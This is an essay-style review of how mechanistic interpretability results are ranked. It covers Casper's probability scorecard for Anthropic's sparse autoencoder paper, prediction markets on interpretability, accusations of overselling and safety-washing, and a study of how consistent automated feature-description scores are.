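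The evidence is weaker for the broader claim in the paper's title. *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty*, another Mechanistic Validity guide, recommends stating which model, task and prompts a finding covers, and warns against presenting a result from one model as a fact about all transformers. The main experiments used Claude models, but the title refers to language models in general, as does the title of Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Neel Nanda has replicated some of the findings on an open model, which makes the broader claim more plausible.

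Anthropic also invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the work a landmark but say that one hallmark of a workspace, "ignition", remains to be fully demonstrated. Ignition in the brain means that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all.

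After seeing a first draft of these comments, Gurnee and colleagues added a test that fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activations settled on one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the part of the activations outside the J-space also settled on one country, only slightly later, so the sudden shift isn't unique to the supposed workspace.

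## What informal rankings cost and distort

Researchers also rank results without any scale, through scorecards, prediction markets, lists of favourite papers and arguments in comment threads. These rankings are quick and can influence what people read and work on. Casper's scorecard for an Anthropic paper is the easiest to examine, because he published his probabilities beforehand and anyone can check the arithmetic.

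### A scorecard for one paper

On 5 May 2024 Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do and gave each a probability. The paper came out later that month and described features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged that the paper had done only the first three. The full list is in Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on a play-money prediction market.

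| | Prediction | Probability (%) | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People look at what activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense | 99 | Yes |
| 2 | Turning hand-picked features up or down changes the output as expected | 95 | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80 | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats methods like LoRA | 20 | No |
| 5 | Running a model through its autoencoder removes abilities that the autoencoder's training data did not exercise | 20 | No |
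| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25 | No |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5 | No |
| 8 | Detecting abnormal inputs without examples of them | 15 | No |
| 9 | Making a model more robust by training it while disturbing its features | 10 | No |
| 10 | Making arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the features | 5 | No |

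Casper added 1 − p to the paper's score for each item it did, where p is the probability he had given, and subtracted p for each item it didn't do. This means that p comes off for every item, and each item done adds 1:

score = items done − sum of the probabilities = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The probabilities sum to the number of successes Casper expected on average, so the score measures how far the paper fell short of his expectations. The paper achieved all of the first three items, where he expected 2.74 successes, and none of the other seven, where he expected one.

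Under this rule every item is worth one point, however hard it is. A paper that did only items 7, 9 and 10 would also have scored −0.74, although Casper thought each had at most a 10% chance. The score also depends on the forecaster. Someone who had given each of the last seven items a 5% chance would have scored the same paper at −0.09, and someone who had given each 50% would have scored it at −3.24. One disputed item can change the sign. Casper did not count item 6, because Anthropic had not shown that its method could compete with others. A judge who counted it would have given the paper +0.26.

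The shortfall is also small compared with ordinary luck. If the items were independent, the variance of the number done would be the sum of p × (1 − p), or about 1.04, which makes the standard deviation about 1.02. The paper was therefore about 0.73 standard deviations below average. By Casper's own probabilities, a paper would do three items or fewer about 43% of the time. In reality the items are probably linked, since a team that compares one application with baselines is likely to compare others too. That would widen the spread and make the shortfall even less remarkable. (Casper said of his next set of predictions that the items were not independent, and that this arguably made the score a flawed measure.)

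The same results are good evidence that Casper forecasts well. Everything he had put above 50% happened, and nothing he had put below 50% did. The average squared gap between his probabilities and the outcomes was 0.022, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to everything. One reader defended Casper's verdict on the paper by comparing it to a fall in a company's share price when profits are healthy but lower than investors had hoped. The comparison is fair, but most people who see a negative score will take it as a judgement of the paper's quality.

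The list also left out the paper's main question, which was whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. Anthropic had earlier applied them to a model with a single layer. A reader pointed out that independent researchers could run many of the experiments Casper wanted, but not the one on Claude. The list did include items 4 and 5, which Casper himself said would not be interpretability. Together they account for 0.4 of the 3.74 items he expected.

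### The next paper, and the markets

In October 2024 Casper made eight new predictions about what the next paper on sparse autoencoders from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would achieve. A result counted only if the method was competitive with suitable baselines. He gave a 60% chance to fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data, and between 10% and 20% to each of the others, such as finding new attacks on a model or making arbitrary edits. The probabilities add up to an expected 1.65 results out of eight.

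Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that "the next paper" depends on how a team divides up its work. If his colleagues got good results on any one of the eight items, they would probably publish that result alone instead of waiting for more. If a team succeeds at two items and publishes them together, the paper scores 2 − 1.65 = 0.35, but if it publishes them separately, the first paper scores 1 − 1.65 = −0.65. Shah recommended predicting what would happen by a particular date instead.

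Casper replied that 1.65 items still seemed a reasonable expectation, but he promised not to complain much about a paper that did one thing really well. Another commenter suggested that Casper must have meant the next big paper, one about as newsworthy as Anthropic's, and that a big paper would not report a negative result. But a negative result can be more useful than another success, and a careful comparison that found autoencoders failed at all eight tasks would get −1.65, the lowest possible score.

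Prediction markets do set dates, but they depend just as much on how somebody words the question. When Casper made his new predictions, forecasters on a Metaculus question posted by Nanda gave a 63% chance that sparse autoencoders, or a similar technique, would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year. Casper admired the question's rules and thought the probability was too low. A single success is enough to resolve a question like this as "yes", so the forecast is about how the best of many attempts will do.

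The Manifold question was much more demanding. It asked whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of Casper's original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three were already done, so a "yes" required five of the remaining seven. Manifold showed a 16% chance at one point while the question was open, and the question resolved "no" on 2 June. The answer would have been "no" whether researchers had managed none of the seven or four. The person who resolved the question didn't report searching the literature. They presumed the answer was "no" and left a short time for anyone to argue otherwise.

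Other markets have similar weaknesses. One was on how many of 200 open problems in interpretability people would solve by 2025. The resolver counted the entries marked as solved in two online documents and found 29, or 14.5%, which Manifold records as 14%. A solution that nobody entered in the documents would not have counted, and a minor problem counted as much as a major one.

Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* had two traders and stood at 50%, so it was hardly a forecast. Its rules allowed a "yes" if anyone ever ran a certain evaluation and got a result significant at the 10% level. If ten teams each had a 10% chance of getting such a result by luck, at least one would get it 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

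A clear threshold can also leave out much of what makes research worthwhile. In a discussion of a market on whether anyone would fully understand a model by 2028, one commenter doubted it but still expected the attempt to produce useful ideas. The commenter worried that people often treat a low probability of full success as a reason not to try. Such markets could plausibly have that effect, though the commenter offered no evidence of how often it happens.

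### Overselling and safety-washing

In *EIS XIII* Casper also accused Anthropic of overselling its work. He called the paper's experiments brilliant but objected to broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He thought people could read a great deal into such claims, while the company could retreat to a narrower meaning if challenged. The paper also omitted some earlier work on interpretability illusions, where a component seems to have a clear meaning but doesn't. Casper added that Anthropic does not submit this research to peer review, that its staff promote every release with similar posts, and that it seemed to have arranged for a New York Times article to appear alongside the paper.

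He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", doing research to make a company look safe, explained the team's work better than an interest in practical safety did. The missing baselines are consistent with that suspicion, but also with a team that first wanted to know whether its method worked on a large model at all.

Casper thought the publicity had already misled policymakers. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that AI safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". A commenter found the same claim in a letter to President Biden whose signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the firm's founders. According to the commenter, Carmack said he had not proofread the letter, and he and someone named Casado both admitted the claim was false.

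The claim was certainly wrong, but it is much less clear that Anthropic caused it. Casper mentioned the memo on the day the new paper came out, so that paper can't have led to the claim, though earlier publicity might have. Several readers defended the company. One pointed out that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, had told the New York Times that many challenges remained. The paper also acknowledges that it is unclear whether its measures capture what matters. Another reader thought the investors had lied to governments, and rejected the idea that Anthropic's hype had misled them.

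Casper accepted most of this but still thought that confident headlines had contributed to the misunderstanding. Another commenter suggested that researchers write with hostile readers in mind, but admitted that this might not be worth the effort. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose remarks in an earlier online discussion had helped Casper write the post, took a middle position. He thought people had consistently overrated the team's work and that the team could do more to prevent it. This worried him because one of the field's main aims is to detect subtle and dangerous failures, which requires people who are hard to impress.

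Anthropic's researchers have also been candid about the limits of their work in less prominent places. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, introducing preliminary work on classifiers built from autoencoder features, wrote that many of the theorised benefits of such features "have not yet been realized". They asked readers to treat their results like remarks at a lab meeting. Such caveats suggest that the researchers did not hide these limits, but policymakers are more likely to read a newspaper than a preliminary research report.

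The most useful criticism of the paper concerned its evidence rather than its motives or its score. One commenter looked at passages that activated a feature for dangerous AI and found that some with only weak activation were plainly about the subject, including one with the line "Destroy all technology other than their own". The commenter had picked this example by hand, but if such cases are common, a monitor that responds only to strong activation would miss them. The same commenter asked whether changing the sycophancy features altered the model's score on an existing sycophancy benchmark. Both points could lead to experiments, whereas the paper's score of −0.74 gives researchers nothing specific to test.

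### What gets attention

A model that constantly brings up the Golden Gate Bridge makes a better story than a table showing a linear probe ahead by a few points. One commenter on Casper's post defended eye-catching results because they build excitement for interpretability, and another said that hype exposes flaws by attracting sharp criticism. Greenblatt would have preferred less excitement about this kind of research. Excitement probably does bring in people and money, but they go to the kind of work that produced it, which may not be the work that most needs doing.

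Leo Gao makes a related complaint, that more rigorous papers look less impressive. Suppose two teams study the same circuit. One replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages over the task's own prompts and reports that the circuit keeps 85% of the model's performance. The other uses a stricter replacement and reports 45%. The second team has learned more about the circuit, but anyone who ranks the papers by their headline figures will rank its paper lower. A stricter test did lower the score of the GPT-2 circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John. It is harder to establish whether lower scores discourage people from running strict tests, because the tests they decide against don't appear in any paper.

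Informal results can also circulate before the strongest baselines are ready. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes its findings as substantially more negative than those in a post from the same project a few months earlier. Anyone who relied on the first post alone would have overrated sparse autoencoders. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the correction.

Negative results can also attract attention, and opinion may then become too negative. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of the technique's popularity in 2024 to Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers he mentored. Opinion seemed to turn when his team at DeepMind announced its disappointing results, after which people told agarriga that sparse autoencoders simply don't work. agarriga considers this an overcorrection, even though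 autoencoders had not helped in the author's own research.

One of agarriga's examples shows that a blanket verdict on a method can miss the cases where it works. Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and by this account still explain only about 80% of the variation. Marks and colleagues therefore added an "error node" to their circuits, containing whatever the autoencoder left out. If ablating this node changes a behaviour a lot, the features have missed something important for it; if the change is small, they cover it fairly well. Researchers can thus use an imperfect autoencoder on the behaviours it captures and identify those it doesn't.

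Verdicts on the whole field lose even more detail. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott titled a 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, but "mechanistic interpretability" includes both the explanation of modular addition and autoencoder probes for harmful intent. Anyone giving a single verdict has to weigh the success of the first against the failure of the second, and two people who agree on all the evidence can still reach different verdicts because they care about different uses.

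Lists of favourite papers have a milder version of the same problem. Nanda has published one for people entering the field. A newcomer who has time for 20 papers will sensibly start with such a list, then tend to cite its papers, repeat their methods and compare new work with them. A paper that isn't on the list may get fewer readers for years, whatever its quality. LessWrong, the forum where Casper posts, also selects posts for its front page and chooses about fifty a year for lasting prominence. It promoted his criticism of Anthropic this way, so such lists do not always favour large companies or good news. It is plausible that a place on a list changes what researchers do, but nobody in these debates measured by how much.

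### Whether numerical scores avoid the problem

One could hope to replace all this opinion with measurement, such as the automated scores for descriptions of autoencoder features. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how much these scores depend on the procedure. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scores:

- **Simulation:** how well a language model can predict the feature's activity on each token from the description.
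- **Detection:** how well it can pick out the passages that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** how well it can tell whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity:** whether the feature is most active on examples of the described concept and not on other text.

They then changed one part of the procedure at a time and scored the same features again. To measure agreement they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

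ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance between features is 0.01 and a typical feature's own scores have a variance of 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. Three-quarters of the variation then comes from the procedure. Researchers usually call anything below 0.5 poor and anything from 0.75 upwards good. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

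| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

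The second row is the most worrying, because a feature's score should not depend on which passages were randomly sampled. Some of the variation in the first row is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on code and on encyclopedia articles. But the top ten features also failed to match when van der Ben and colleagues switched between two collections of general web text. With 250 features, two randomly chosen sets of ten would share 0.4 features on average, and the actual overlap was lower.

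Average scores can stay the same between runs even when the ranking of features changes. Suppose feature A scores 0.9 on the first run and 0.5 on the second, while feature B scores 0.5 and then 0.9. The average is 0.7 both times, but the ranking has reversed. Researchers often choose particular features to steer with or inspect, so the ranking matters more to them than the average.

The paper also claims that procedure matters more than the design of the autoencoder. For example, in simulation on Pythia, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. But the design's share could be small because the three designs in the study produce equally interpretable features, in which case a perfect measure would also give a small share. Random errors in the scores of individual features also shrink when researchers average over hundreds of them. If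 the error for one feature is 0.2, the error for the average of 250 is about 0.2 / √250 = 0.013, provided that the errors are independent.

Comparisons between papers are a bigger problem, because two teams may use different text. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the source of the text. One team could report 0.70 and another 0.57 for the same autoencoder, and a reader who ranked them would think the first team had a better design. The gap between designs also depends on the score used. The largest gap between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same pair differed by 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing.

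Numerical scores therefore don't remove the problem, but they make it easier to find. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only one scoring model, one layer in each language model and between 100 and 267 features at a time. They tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure interpretability, so a score that passed would still need further support. They recommend repeating an evaluation with several random sets of passages, and reporting the text source, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions.

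A measure can distort research simply by being available. Nanda recalls that in the first half of 2024 his team at DeepMind had some mediocre measures of how well autoencoders reconstruct a model, and worked on improving the scores because they could be improved. He doesn't think he learned much from it. This is one team's recollection, but it is first-hand evidence that a team can spend months improving a score without anyone having shown that a better score means a more useful method.

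### What rankings do well

Casper's list has an advantage over most praise and criticism of papers because he committed himself before he saw the results. He also named competing methods for several items. He wrote that to be useful, item 5 would have to beat an ordinary autoencoder and model distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs), and item 6 would have to compete with simply screening the training data. A team that wanted to impress him knew what to compare its method with. When the score turned out to measure something odd, anyone could see why, because the probabilities were public. A vague remark that a paper was disappointing would have been much harder to examine.

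The LessWrong editor who promoted the post gave two further reasons to value it. Predicting results may train researchers to choose better projects, and a review published while people are still discussing a new paper helps readers put it in context. Funders and newcomers can't read everything, so they will rely on somebody's ranking even if it isn't written down. If the ranking is published, others can at least dispute the reasons for it.

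Researchers could also test informal rankings the way van der Ben and colleagues tested automated scores. Several people could independently place the same ten papers in Casper's tiers and compare their answers. If they agreed on the modular addition paper but put the chess study in three different tiers, readers would know that the chess study's rating depended on who made it.
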